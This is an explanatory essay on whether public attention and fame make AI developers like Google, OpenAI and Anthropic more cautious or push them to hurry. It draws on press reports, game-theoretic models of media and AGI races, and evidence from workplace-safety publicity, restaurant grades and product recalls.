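# Whether public attention and name recognition make AI developers more or less cautious

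## What public attention is and how it could change a company's decisions

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The release brought artificial intelligence (AI) to a mass audience and made a few of the companies that develop it household names. Fame could make a company more careful with its products, because more people hear about its mistakes. It could also push the company to release products faster, because users and investors go to the products that get the most attention.

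Google faced both pressures in December 2022. Concern for its reputation had kept its chatbot, LaMDA, from the public, and ChatGPT's fame was now pushing the company to release one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that month that the company had to move "conservatively" with LaMDA because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT because of ‘risk’* (2022), which drew on a CNBC report. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times the same month that ChatGPT's success had led Google's management to declare a "code red" and move staff onto new AI products.

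### Attention, fame and caution

Public attention is how much the public and the press notice something. It matters whether they notice AI in general, one company, or one danger, such as false medical advice or help with building a weapon. Attention to one of these can rise or fall without the others, though anger at AI in general is sometimes directed at a single company. When Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, Gizmodo cited a CNBC report that the company's prospectus would list public antipathy to its product and to data centers as a "key risk factor".

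The best yearly measure of public attention to AI in general comes from surveys of US adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The share who had heard or read "a lot" about AI was 26% in 2022, 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in February 2026. Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, so that year's figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The share who had heard at least a little grew less, from 85% in 2022 to 96% in 2026, because most people had already heard of AI. Awareness of chatbots rose faster than awareness of AI in general, with the share who had heard a lot about them going from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in 2026.

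Those numbers do not show whether people liked what they heard. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the same February survey of 5,119 adults, found that about two-thirds thought AI was advancing too fast and only 2% too slowly. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. Yet 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. So many of the people these companies are competing for distrust them.

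At the level of the single company, "fame" covers several things that are easy to run together:

- Media salience is how much press coverage a company gets, and how prominent that coverage is.
- Name recognition is the share of people surveyed who have heard of the company or its product.
- The user base is the number or share of people who use its products.
- Brand exposure is how much the company stands to lose, across all its products, if one of them damages its name.

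In late 2022, Google had one of the best-known names in the world and no chatbot open to the general public. Its brand exposure was very large, because a bad chatbot could make people trust its search engine less. OpenAI became famous in a few weeks and had little other business that a bad answer could harm. When employees asked whether Google was losing its edge, executives replied, in Gizmodo's summary, that small startups had little to lose, while Google's mistakes could taint its brand. Anthropic's position differs from both. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, judged that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Even so, the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files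 Its S-1*.

Caution needs an equally narrow definition because every developer claims to be cautious. Here it means giving something up to lower risk, such as by delaying a model, testing it before release, restricting who may use it, publishing the test results, or withdrawing it after release. Outsiders can usually date and verify these steps. Expressing concern does not meet this definition. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that talk of existential risk was for years "unusually cheap" for Anthropic and even helped to sell its products, whereas a company that misstates its risks in a prospectus faces legal liability. This is a good reason to take a prospectus more seriously than an interview, although warning investors does not make a model safer.

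A company's motive can be unclear even when the date of its action is certain. Google's reluctance to release a chatbot in 2022 looks like caution, and its executives described it that way. But Grant and Metz pointed out that chatbots were poorly suited to carrying digital ads, which had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021. Holding the chatbot back protected the advertising business as well as the public, and we cannot tell from the delay alone how much each mattered to Google.

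### How scrutiny could make a company careful

The scrutiny effect is the encouragement to caution that comes from attention raising the price of a mistake. It works through a sequence of steps, and each has to hold:

1. A product fails in a way that someone outside the company can see.
2. A user or reporter makes the failure public, and people connect it with the company's name.
3. Customers, investors, staff or officials respond by withdrawing something the company needs.
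4. Managers come to expect such losses and spend money or time beforehand to avoid them.

Anthropic's prospectus is useful on the third step because the company had to tell investors what could harm it. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages describe events that could harm "our reputation and brand", along with its business and finances, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

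In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes expected the failure of an AI agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf, to hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or lost trust among business customers. Rolfes treats slower deployments as a harm to shareholders, but someone worried about the technology might call them caution.

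There is less evidence about staff. The State of AI describes a researcher, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. If many recruits choose an employer for its safety reputation, a company that damages that reputation will find hiring harder, but one person's story cannot show how common this is.

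The remaining loss is legal freedom, meaning a company's room to operate without new rules or official penalties. In slides from around the start of 2023, Google's managers anticipated more pressure for AI regulation as concern grew about misinformation, bias and copyright, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Khaleej Times.

Public attention can also discourage caution. The Pentagon dispute followed Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also told investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A powerful part of a company's audience may dislike a precaution more than it would have disliked the risk.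 In that case, more attention makes the company less cautious, even if it has no rival.

Customers can also embrace a product despite its failures. In an interview for *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026), Fox, the executive who oversees Google's search engine, recalled being surprised by how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was and by how readily consumers took to it anyway. Errors that anyone could see did OpenAI little harm. Pichai thought they would have hurt Google more. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that, looking back in 2025, he said Google had not yet got its chatbot to a level where people "would've been okay with Google putting out that product". If he was right, the same wrong answer does more damage to a company with a more trusted name. But this was a manager's belief about customers, and Google never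 tested it.

### How competition could make it hurry

The competition effect starts with a rival's popularity. Managers see people trying the rival's product and fear losing their own users. They expect investors and skilled researchers to follow the users. They then move staff and money to a competing product, and its pre-release reviews get shorter.

Google had a concrete reason for such fear in 2023, when Samsung was reportedly considering replacing it with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on Samsung devices. Google's contract with Samsung was reportedly worth $3 billion a year. Fortune (2023) noted that Bing had until recently been "more of a punch line than anything else" and that its new appeal came from AI.

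In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3. ChatGPT still had the larger audience, with 800 million weekly users against Gemini's 650 million monthly ones, but capital and talent were also at stake. Goldman reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and had lost dozens of top researchers to other companies. Altman postponed projects such as advertising, put more resources into ChatGPT and promised a new model within a week or so. Goldman's account doesn't mention any cut in safety testing. The case therefore supports the early part of the sequence, in which a rival's success leads to fear and a change of plans, but it leaves open the most important part, whether the new plans make the company less cautious.

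Google's slides come closer to showing a change in the company's decisions. They described a fast track called the "Green Lane", meant to speed up approval by the employees who check whether products are fair and ethical, and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in a release. Both are changes to the review itself, so they are better evidence than a manager's sense of urgency. Google had already set up the Green Lane when the Times described it, but the recalibration was still a plan. The article added that the consequences of the faster approach were not yet clear.

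The competition effect includes the pressure a company feels from a rival's fame, but not from a rival's ability. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz concluded from the same investor document that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. A company could feel all of these pressures even if the public had never heard of any AI developer.

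Google's situation in 2022 makes the two somewhat easier to separate. Its own researchers had developed the technology at the heart of ChatGPT, and its chatbot LaMDA may have been a match for ChatGPT, according to the Times. So Google's managers cannot have learned much from ChatGPT about what a chatbot could do. If Fox remembers correctly, they learned that the public wanted one even with its faults.

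### Care that moves from one danger to another

Both effects change how cautious a company is overall. Attention might instead change which dangers the company guards against, while leaving its total caution about the same. People readily notice visible harm, which is a failure that ordinary users or reporters can see and show to others, such as an offensive or false answer. But they can't observe a severe hazard, such as a danger of mass harm or loss of control, until it happens.

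Google's slides fit this possibility. The company prioritized accurate facts, safety and keeping out misinformation for the planned demonstration of a chatbot in its search engine, the product the public knew best. It set a lower bar for other products, aiming to reduce, but not fully prevent, problems such as hate speech and misinformation. It named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks, all of which could lead to complaints or lawsuits.

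In Pew's 2026 survey, 29% of adults mentioned chatbots when asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and 8% mentioned robots and science fiction. Roughly seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure. A company that let such concerns guide its spending would work hard on what its chatbot says and what happens to users' data, but would feel much less pressure to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

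None of this proves that work on visible harms takes resources away from anything else. The slides date from a time when the models were far weaker, and they do not show Google moving staff from severe hazards to search. Some spending may even reduce both kinds of harm, since a team hired to catch offensive answers can also catch dangerous ones. But a tally of all a company's precautions could hide a shift from severe to visible harms, because a company that doubles its checks for rude answers and halves its checks for dangerous knowledge may look unchanged.

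### Why the effect is hard to measure

A simple comparison of famous and obscure developers would be misleading, because fame usually grows along with capability, revenue and company size. A capable model draws users, who bring revenue and press coverage, and the revenue pays for a more capable model. If well-known developers turned out to take more precautions, fame might not be the reason. A more capable model may need more safeguards, a richer company can afford a larger testing staff, and a bigger company has more lawyers to insist on testing. Anthropic is a useful case because it has large revenue but a small consumer following. However, it is only one company, and its founders built it around safety from the start.

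Cause can run backwards as well. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was itself news, so in that case a precaution produced the attention.

A deeper problem is that nobody can observe what a company would have done without the attention. Pichai has offered an estimate, saying that if ChatGPT had not appeared, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Taken at face value, this means that a rival's fame led Google to release its chatbot a few months sooner, with less time for further work. That is a modest effect, though a few months of testing could matter a good deal in a field that moves this fast. However, Pichai was speaking almost three years later and had reason to present Google as neither reckless nor inattentive. Fox, who told advertisers in 2026 that rushing would have been wrong for Google, had a similar incentive.

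Decisions to hold a product back are also harder to observe than launches, which are public. LaMDA's delay became known because employees challenged their managers at a staff meeting and CNBC learned how the managers answered. Companies have presumably shelved other products for fear of the headlines without any reporter hearing of it. A history built from known releases will tend to miss these cases and understate how much scrutiny makes companies cautious.

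## What formal models predict

Formal models start from assumptions about what a company gains and loses from each choice, and are used to work out which choice benefits it most. They do not depend on records of what companies released or shelved. The results follow from the assumptions, so they cannot show how AI developers behave, but they can show which facts matter. Models of press coverage suggest that attention can make developers careful, while models of races suggest that rivalry makes them hurry. These results differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about who wins the customers.

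### A game between developers, users and the press

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, study a game in which a developer meets one user at a time. The developer offers a safe or an unsafe product, and the safe one costs an extra c to make. If the user adopts the product, the developer gains b, whether or not it is safe. The user benefits from a safe product and loses more from an unsafe one, but can't tell them apart without help.

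Users can turn to the media for help. A reliable outlet investigates developers and identifies them correctly with probability q, and its followers pay a price m for this. An unreliable outlet is free, but its advice is no better than a coin toss. A user can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow either outlet. The table gives the average payoffs, where g is the user's gain from a safe product and h is the harm from an unsafe one.

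| User's strategy | Developer, safe product | Developer, unsafe product | User, safe product | User, unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | −c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always adopts | b − c | b | g | −h |
| Follows unreliable media | b/2 − c | b/2 | g/2 | −h/2 |
| Follows reliable media | qb − c | (1 − q)b | qg − m | −(1 − q)h − m |

Users and developers in this game copy whichever strategy has had the higher payoff instead of planning ahead, so a strategy spreads as long as its payoff is above average.

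### When safety pays

The table is enough to work out when a developer does better by being safe. Suppose that a share a of users always adopt, a share r follow unreliable media and a share x follow reliable media. A safe developer earns on average

b(a + r/2 + qx) − c

and an unsafe developer earns

b(a + r/2 + (1 − q)x).

The terms in a and r are the same in both lines and cancel. Safety pays when

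(2q − 1) · b · x > c.

In most of their calculations, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues set b at 0.4 and q at 0.9, which makes the left-hand side 0.32x. If safety costs 0.1, it is worthwhile only when more than 31% of users follow reliable media. If it costs 0.2, the share must exceed 62.5%. With lower accuracy, at q = 0.6, the left-hand side is only 0.08x, so safety at a cost of 0.1 would not be worthwhile even if every user followed the reliable outlet.

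Whether safety is profitable in this model depends on the share of users who act on accurate reports, not on the number of users. People who adopt a product whatever they hear about it bring the same money to a careful developer as to a careless one. If a product has 100 users, 40 of whom follow reliable media, and the safety cost is 0.1, safety is profitable. If the product becomes famous and gains another 100 users who never check, the share who follow reliable media falls to 20% and safety is no longer profitable. In this game, a company can therefore become much better known and have less reason to be careful.

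That example assumes that safety costs the developer c every time it meets a user, as it would for a product with an expensive safe ingredient. But testing a model before release costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If safety had only a fixed cost C, it would be worthwhile when (2q − 1) · b · n > C, where n is the number of attentive users, not their share. The 100 inattentive newcomers would then make no difference, and attentive newcomers would make safety more worthwhile. Real safety costs include both fixed costs, such as pre-release testing, and costs that grow with each user, such as monitoring conversations. A growing user base could therefore make a developer more or less cautious, depending on who joins.

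Measuring what share of AI users would drop a product after a bad report requires surveys and market data. Fox recalls that consumers took to ChatGPT despite its obvious errors, which suggests that the share was small in late 2022.

### Trust breeds carelessness

In many runs of the model, the population never reached a stable state. When many users follow reliable media, safe developers do well and others copy them. Once nearly every product is safe, paying for reliable news becomes a waste, so users start adopting products without checking whether they are safe. Unsafe developers then exploit these users, which makes reliable news valuable again.

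In one run with g = 0.4, h = 0.8, m = 0.05 and q = 0.9, blind adoption earns users more than following reliable media once about 88% of developers are safe. Refusing everything is the best strategy when fewer than about 30% are safe, because there are too few good products to make up for the cost of the news and its occasional mistakes. If all users refuse, no developer has any reason to pay for safety, so users keep refusing.

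Small differences at the start can determine whether a population keeps cycling or collapses. In the same run, a population that began with half its developers safe kept cycling, while one that began with 45% safe collapsed. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then tried about 1.17 million starting points with a safety cost of 0.1. In 38.6% of them, every developer ended up making unsafe products and every user refused to adopt. In their simulations of 100 users and 50 developers, who occasionally tried a new strategy at random, populations repeatedly escaped this collapse.

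Chatbots are popular, so the present market does not look much like the collapsed one. It may be closer to the part of the cycle in which people adopt without checking, though in the game they do so because products have been safe, not despite distrusting the companies.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues limit the game to harms that fall on the person using the product, such as bad medical advice or a leaked conversation. They leave out copyright violations, biased decisions against minorities and political polarization. People in the game follow reliable media only out of self-interest, so a user has little reason to pay for news about whether a chatbot could help a stranger build a weapon. The attentive share x would probably be much lower for such dangers, even if many people were worried about them.

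### Adding a regulator and a self-interested press

The game above takes the accuracy of reliable media as given. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, let commentators decide whether accuracy is worth the trouble. A commentator can pay to investigate, or can guess. Correct recommendations improve the commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. Investigating pays when

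t · p · (B + W) > I,

where t is the share of users who follow commentators, p the chance that a guess is wrong, B the reputational gain from being right, W the loss from being wrong and I the cost of investigating. If guesses are wrong half the time and every user listens, the reputational stakes, B + W, must be more than twice the cost. When the stakes were low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. So it isn't enough for the press to cover AI heavily. Its audience also has to notice and care when the coverage is wrong.

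Balabanova and colleagues also add a regulator, who can pay to enforce safety rules or do nothing. With their usual values, a developer gains 4 from adoption, pays 0.5 for safety and pays a penalty of 1.5 if the regulator enforces the rules and catches an unsafe product. When commentators investigate developers, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing, because no user adopts its product. Enforcement adds nothing in this case, and regulators in the model stop paying for it. When commentators guess and are wrong half the time, a safe developer earns 1.5 and an unsafe one earns 2. Enforcement then reduces the unsafe developer's earnings to 1.25, which is less than the safe developer earns.

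Good reporting and enforcement are substitutes in that version of the game. In another version, commentators investigate the regulators, and users adopt products only if they hear that enforcement works. Developers then make safe products to avoid the regulators' penalty, so reporting supports enforcement but can't replace it.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game. In each run, one model read a list of the 16 possible outcomes with their payoffs, then chose between two options for each of the four roles. Commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and developers mostly chose safety when commentators were watching them. When commentators watched regulators instead, developers chose the unsafe option more often than the theory predicted. This tests whether players who read the payoffs behave as the theory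 predicts. It's weak evidence about managers, who have no such list and must guess how the public will react.

### Races in which everyone shares the catastrophe

Race models leave out the press and informed customers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which slows it down but makes "doom", an existential catastrophe, less likely. Doom harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

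The main result is that when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI goes from an expected gain for a firm to an expected loss, but firms race anyway. In an account by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

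In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom when there are few firms, because they spend some of the money on safety, but raises the risk when there are many. Public attention could therefore affect risk even if no customers cared about safety. The model would predict less risk per system built if attention brought investment to a few established companies, and more if it drew in many new competitors. After ChatGPT it plausibly did both, so the net prediction is unclear.

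Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one firm can sometimes improve outcomes by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about acting alone, finding that when one lab slows to the pace best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way.

Gan's model has three labs, which choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In its illustrative figures, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. The labs go too fast because each bears only part of the danger that its speed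 creates, and because each improves its odds of winning the commercial prize by arriving sooner. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap between these two risks. Averaged over the two possible orders of removal, it closes 65%.

Those percentages are less informative than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The contest has to be strong because nothing else in the model could produce a race that fast. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Gan also leaves the computing power that serves customers out of a lab's final payoff, so a lab with a trusted product gains nothing from that trust in the model.

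In some models with a shared catastrophe, firms can avoid racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the firms are equally advanced, they both pause if their systems are only slightly more advanced than is safe, and race if they are far beyond that point. According to Gan's summary of the results, a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Publicity about each company's capabilities could therefore help rivals hold back together, even if publicity about its products did not.

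### Whether to release now or test first

The race model closest to Google's decision in 2022 is in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026). Two firms have each developed an AI product and must decide when to release it, over two periods. Each product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns 1 per period if its maker has the market to itself, and the firms split the market if both are in it. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe in the period of its release and costs its maker L, and the maker then withdraws it. Society's loss can be much larger than L.

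A firm that waits can use the first period to test its product in private. But if its rival releases a safe product early, the rival keeps more than half of the market (a share k) in the second period.

Looking at one period alone, a firm with the market to itself expects to gain

E_s = (1 − λ) − λL

from a release. The interesting case is when this is negative, so that releasing an untested product loses money on average. Suppose also that testing catches every flaw. The two firms would then earn the most in total if they both waited. But an early release also brings a gain from getting ahead of the rival:

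E_p = δ · P · (k − ½).

Here δ is the weight of the second period and P is the probability that both products are safe. P equals (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), where ρ is the correlation between the two products' safety. The gain arises only when both products are safe, because otherwise the firms do not share a market.

If the rival waits, releasing early changes a firm's profit by E_s + E_p. If the rival releases early too, the change is E_s/2 + E_p, because the firms split the first period's expected loss. Three outcomes are possible:

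- If E_p is larger than the expected loss, both firms release early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.
- If E_p is between half the loss and the whole loss, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Both may wait, or both may release early out of what the paper calls "fear of missing out".
- If E_p is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

In one example of how fame could enter the calculation, λ is 0.55, δ is 1, and the products share all their flaws, so ρ is 1 and P is 0.45.

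| First firm's share (k) | Cost of a failure to the firm (L) | Gain from getting ahead (E_p) | Expected loss from early release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.10 | Both wait |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.090 | 0.10 | Both wait or both rush |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.10 | Both rush |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.135 | 0.21 | Both wait or both rush |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.135 | 0.32 | Both wait |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.180 | 0.32 | Both wait or both rush |

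Choi and colleagues treat L as legal liability, but losing customers after a publicized failure would affect the calculation in the same way. The scrutiny effect works through L, and in the example a 40% increase in L is enough to change the firm's choice from rushing to waiting. The competition effect works through k. The paper attributes a first firm's advantage partly to the data it collects from users and the trouble of switching to another product. Name recognition would be another reason. Fame can raise both L and k, and the last row shows how a larger k can partly offset the effect of a larger L.

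Firms are more likely to rush when their products are similar, because they are more likely to end up sharing the market, which makes getting ahead worth more. If the flaws in the example were independent, P would fall to about 0.20, and an 80% share for the first firm would no longer be enough to make an early release the best choice whatever the rival does.

Competition can also make firms wait longer than would maximize their combined profits. If testing is poor and the products have similar flaws, each firm would like the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. A company that holds back while a rival's chatbot attracts complaints could be doing this. It would look cautious and would be taking fewer risks, but its caution would depend on another company taking them.

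Choi and colleagues conclude that neither firm should release early if the social harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally. They suggest making firms liable for more of the harm and reducing the first firm's advantage, for instance by supporting open models. Where this isn't enough, they suggest regulating releases directly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also favors private liability, but starts from a harsher assumption. The firm that comes second has no chance of controlling AGI, so in that model racing is rational even if the winner will probably fail to control it.

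The Toulouse model assumes identical firms and leaves out spending on safety research. It also assumes that a firm can stop the harm from a dangerous product by withdrawing it. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives false answers, but much less so for an AI model that has escaped its developer's control.

### A prize for trust or a prize for being first

In the media models, the customers go to the developer that reliable reports call safe, and arriving early is worth nothing. In the race models, the larger prize goes to whoever arrives first. It is easy to put both into the media game. Suppose that skipping safety work also gets a developer to market first, and that this is worth an extra f per user. Safety then pays when

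(2q − 1) · b · x > c + f.

The reward for being first (f) acts like an addition to the cost of safety (c). When b is 0.4, q is 0.9 and c is 0.1, raising f from 0 to 0.1 doubles the share of attentive users needed, from 31% to 62.5%. If f is 0.22 or more, no share is enough, so with these values a fairly modest reward for being first can cancel the influence of a well-informed public.

The models also differ on whether anyone can tell that a product is safe before using it. The media game depends on outlets that can investigate a developer and usually get the answer right. That is plausible for visible harms, since a reporter can question a chatbot and print its answers, but severe hazards are harder to assess. If reporters can only guess whether a model could help with a biological weapon, q is one half, so 2q − 1 is zero and the developer gains nothing from safety, however closely people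 follow the news. Better outside testing would raise q, but someone would have to pay for it, and the commentators in Balabanova and colleagues' game pay to investigate only when their audience rewards accuracy.

In the Toulouse model, customers learn whether a product is safe by watching what happens after its release. Choi and colleagues point out that the first firm's larger market share can also be seen as a premium for a safe technology, because the firm keeps that share only if its product proves safe. Trust still attracts customers, but a firm earns it by releasing early and being lucky enough that its product proves safe. A rival that spent the same period testing in private has no public safety record to show customers. If independent testers could confirm the rival's results before release, it could compete for the premium without going first.

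## What publicity has done to safety in other industries

Independent testers could give a careful AI developer a public safety record before release. Government inspectors already do something similar for factories and restaurants, and economists have studied how businesses respond when the results become public. In some cases, businesses got publicity for reasons that had little to do with their own behavior. An agency might issue a press release about every fine above a certain amount, or a county might suddenly require restaurants to show their hygiene grades. Researchers can then compare businesses that got the publicity with similar ones that did not, which nobody can do for OpenAI or Google.

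Most of these studies are about attention to one company or one danger, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a whole technology becomes famous. The factories and restaurants in them also couldn't win a new market by being first, so the studies measure the effect of scrutiny with little of the opposing effect of competition.

### When violations become public

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, unintentionally created an unusually good test of how publicity affects safety. In May 2009, its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, and to send it to local newspapers and trade publications. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory with $41,000 in penalties was probably about as dangerous as one with $39,000,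 but it was more likely to make the news. OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers could not adjust to it beforehand.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to study how one employer's bad press affected others nearby. The data covered 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. Inspections prompted by serious accidents also fell there, which suggests that employers had improved more than their paperwork. For comparison, Johnson cites earlier research in which an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to deter as many violations as one press release. Even with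 its state counterparts, the agency inspects less than 1% of the workplaces it covers each year.

A neighbor's bad press might make a manager think that OSHA was cracking down, or worry about what workers would do with similar news about their own employer. To separate these explanations, Johnson compared places with strong and weak labor unions. Employers improved substantially where unions were strong, whether or not their own workers belonged to one, but did not improve at all where unions were weak. Fear of inspectors alone would not obviously produce that difference. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the most likely explanation is that bad publicity helps workers make demands and that unions give them more bargaining power. Johnson reported in 2022 that the effect was also larger in areas with robust local newspapers.

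Diners can respond to poor hygiene by eating somewhere else. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) covers 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the grades appeared, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterward, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, and the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.

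Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and estimated that the grades had reduced them by 20%. This became the study's best-known result, but it is also the weakest. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019) extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect" there.

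In their reply, Jin and Leslie defended their original conclusion but acknowledged that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began years before the grades. Ho and colleagues noted, however, that even better research designs could miss a substantial effect, so the grades may still have prevented some illness. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The safest conclusion is that customers paid attention to the grades and restaurants tried to earn better ones, but we don't know whether fewer people got sick.

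Foreign publicity can also change how companies behave. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, studied Russian companies that violated their shareholders' rights between 1999 and 2002. Coverage in the British and American press made a company more likely to reverse a violation. But journalists might have preferred stories about companies that were about to give in. To address this, Dyck and colleagues predicted coverage from the shares held at the start of the period by an investment fund that lobbied foreign journalists to cover such violations. The effect remained. This evidence is less convincing than the OSHA result, because the fund may have bought shares in companies it expected to be able to influence. Part of the pressure came from the companies' reputation abroad and part from regulators whom the coverage had forced to act.

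### Whether investors punish defects

A dangerous car might cost its maker much more than the repairs if investors expect customers to lose trust. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, tried to measure this with an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with its normal behavior. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) reports that companies in the 1985 study lost market value equal to twelve times the direct cost of a recall. If that is right, a $10 million recall would cost shareholders $120 million, and managers would have a strong reason to prevent defects.

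Later studies cast doubt on this. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) removed recalls that overlapped with others and found no significant loss on average. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, looked at recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles over a much longer period and also found no significant effect. The table uses Stephan's figures for all three studies.

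| Study | Recalls | Average abnormal change in share price over 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, from 1975 to 1981 | −2.48% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29, from the same period | −0.31% (not significant) |
| Stephan | 201, from 1980 to 2016 | +0.3% (not significant) |

*The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) covers 91 major recalls that The Wall Street Journal had not reported in advance. Share prices fell, then recovered most of the loss after about a week. Lasting losses were largely limited to Chrysler, which was financially vulnerable, and to 1977–78, when the US government was enforcing recalls vigorously. Stephan's thesis leaves out Chrysler, so it cannot show whether financially weak companies still suffer.

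Even a large loss may not deter a manager who expects to avoid it. Bromiley and Marcus used a simple rule from the economics of crime. Suppose that ignoring a defect saves a company G, that exposure would cost it L, and that the probability of exposure is p. Ignoring the defect is unprofitable only when

p · L > G.

If ignoring a safety defect saves a company $50 million and exposure would cost it $200 million, the company has a financial reason to fix the defect only if the chance of exposure is more than 25%. Bromiley and Marcus applied this calculation to a company with 1.5 million defective vehicles and concluded that the stock market was not a sufficient deterrent unless enforcement was vigorous and a recall very likely.

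Managers also have to notice how investors judge the company's conduct. During the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a crash, a Ford financial officer observed that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted it. They had risen after Ford announced a quarterly loss and a dividend cut. A manager who learned from those price changes would conclude that share prices had little to do with the company's conduct.

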